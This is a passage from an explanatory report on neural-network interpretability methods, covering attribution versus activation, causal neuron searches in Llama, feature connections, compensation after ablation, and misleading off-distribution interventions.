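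An attribution map can have diagonal stripes even if the neuron's activation never changes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on every prompt, and its output weight is 1 for numbers ending in 5 and 0 for all others. Its attribution to the correct answer is then 2 when the sum ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. The map has diagonal stripes, although the neuron doesn't detect anything about the sum. Interpreting an attribution map therefore requires looking at the activation map too.

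High attribution also doesn't guarantee that changing a neuron will change the answer. When Arora and colleagues asked the same model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found six groups of neurons with high attribution and relevant descriptions. They multiplied each group's activations by factors between −4 and 4. This could change the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state.

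### Comparing attribution with a causal search

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so it may poorly predict what happens when a researcher removes a neuron. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested gradients against the layer-18 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found in Llama-3.1-8B with a causal search. They ranked that layer's neurons by the average size of their attribution over 256 prompts for each task and took the top 40.

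The top 40 neurons included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty random neurons would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average, so the method works far better than chance. It needs only one forward and one backward pass per prompt. But it missed 11 of the known addition neurons, and 23 of its top 40 for addition were not on the known list. Some of those 23 may be addition neurons, since Feucht and colleagues thought their own threshold had missed some.

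Shilov and colleagues then compared attribution directly with activation. For each of a million prompts, they used several scores to pick the five highest-ranked neurons in each layer, and they grouped neurons that often ranked highly together. They counted a group as explaining a prompt if removing the group changed the prediction, and keeping it while removing almost all the other MLP neurons in at least one layer did not.

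| Score used to pick neurons | New prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| None (neurons shuffled between groups) | 2.91% |

Groups chosen by activation did no better than shuffled ones. This could have been because raw activations are not comparable between neurons, but correcting for that by multiplying each activation by the length of its neuron's output vector made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that the most active neurons on a prompt are often not the ones that determine the prediction. Activation is still relevant, since activation and gradient together did much better than the gradient alone.

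### What a unit connects to

A unit can also affect the output through later units, so its connections to them are further evidence of its role. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?". Both responded to the word "green" in similar texts and directly promoted tokens related to green. But suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the other had no effect.

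The two features differed in what they fed into. The effective one was connected to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was connected to features for the numerical codes that represent colours in software, which suggested that it should matter for a question about those codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this second feature, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

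To find such connections, they weighted the link between two features by how often the features are active together. This reduces the interference that makes raw weights between features hard to interpret.

They tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would give 0.5:

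| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Example texts | 0.457 |
| Example texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Example texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked about 2.4 on average, compared with 2.8 for example texts alone and 3 for guessing. Downstream connections therefore help modestly, though ten groups is a small test. Example texts alone did only slightly better than guessing, but the researchers had deliberately chosen features that looked alike.

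Anthropic did not run this test on arithmetic. But two features with the same operand plot could differ in the same way if one leads to features that promote the answer and the other leads to features that use the sum in a further calculation.

### Compensation after ablation

Ablation measures a unit's effect on the output directly, but it can make an important unit look unimportant because the rest of the model also responds to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.

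Redundancy has the same result. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama that make it choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". They removed all the other MLP neurons in the six layers concerned, except four that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, and then removed every combination of the six. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the prediction moved.

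| Neurons kept from the six | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron can perform most of the group's function alone, yet removing it from the group of six has almost no effect. Someone who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

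*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that much of the apparent compensation comes from later units that always work against an earlier one, rather than from a reaction to damage. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score of the right answer and a later unit, which the paper calls a counterweight, responds by subtracting 3. When a researcher ablates the neuron, the counterweight stops subtracting, so the score falls by 7 rather than 10. The smaller drop makes the later unit appear to compensate for the lost neuron.

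They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of the signal in these neurons, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neurons their values from the opposite statement. If compensation were a reaction to damage, later units should start to respond only after the signal had weakened enough. Instead, their contributions to the verdict followed roughly straight lines:

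contribution = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier neurons, and γ is negative for counterweights. Of 81 later units, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91. The evidence comes from a single task, and the researchers chose units whose output weights involved words for truth or falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

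The same scale shows why setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. If its activation would be a on the current statement and a′ on the opposite one, setting it to v gives a strength of

λ = (a + a′ − 2v) / (a′ − a)

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false counterpart. The signal disappears at the midpoint, 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −4 on the true statement, far beyond the value for a false statement. On the false statement it gives λ = 4, which makes the signal for "false" four times as strong. Replacing the activation with its average comes closer to removing the signal, but Ahmad and colleagues found that the resulting strength still varied widely between prompts.

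### Activations outside the normal range

Large interventions can also put a model into states that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods produce such states, and noted that some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. The experiments on addition that reversed features in Haiku or enlarged the number circles in Llama may have had the same problem.

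A combination of activations can be abnormal even when each activation is normal on its own. Suppose a model represents numbers as points on a circle of radius 1, using one neuron for each coordinate. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 41% farther from the centre than the circle. Patching one neuron at a time can therefore produce a point that does not represent any number.

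A state that natural inputs don't produce may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. It is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues constructed a small circuit in which an intervention produces the expected answer through a unit that no natural input activates. The experiment appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the circuit works, but the circuit never works that way on natural inputs.

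Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, examined how easily this happens. In four language models, they planted pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then ran about 1.4 million interventions. They switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them. One of the methods they tested was distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues had used to find the addition directions in Llama. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes got most of their effect from the planted pathways, as long as those pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range. A search that rewards the expected answer can therefore use a hidden pathway if there is one.

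Ordinary models seem to have few pathways of this kind. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons being outside their normal range. The exception was a test of Qwen2.5-7B on singular and plural verbs, where the share was about 30% when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that normally carry the information. They did not test Llama, and their method often missed planted pathways in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.
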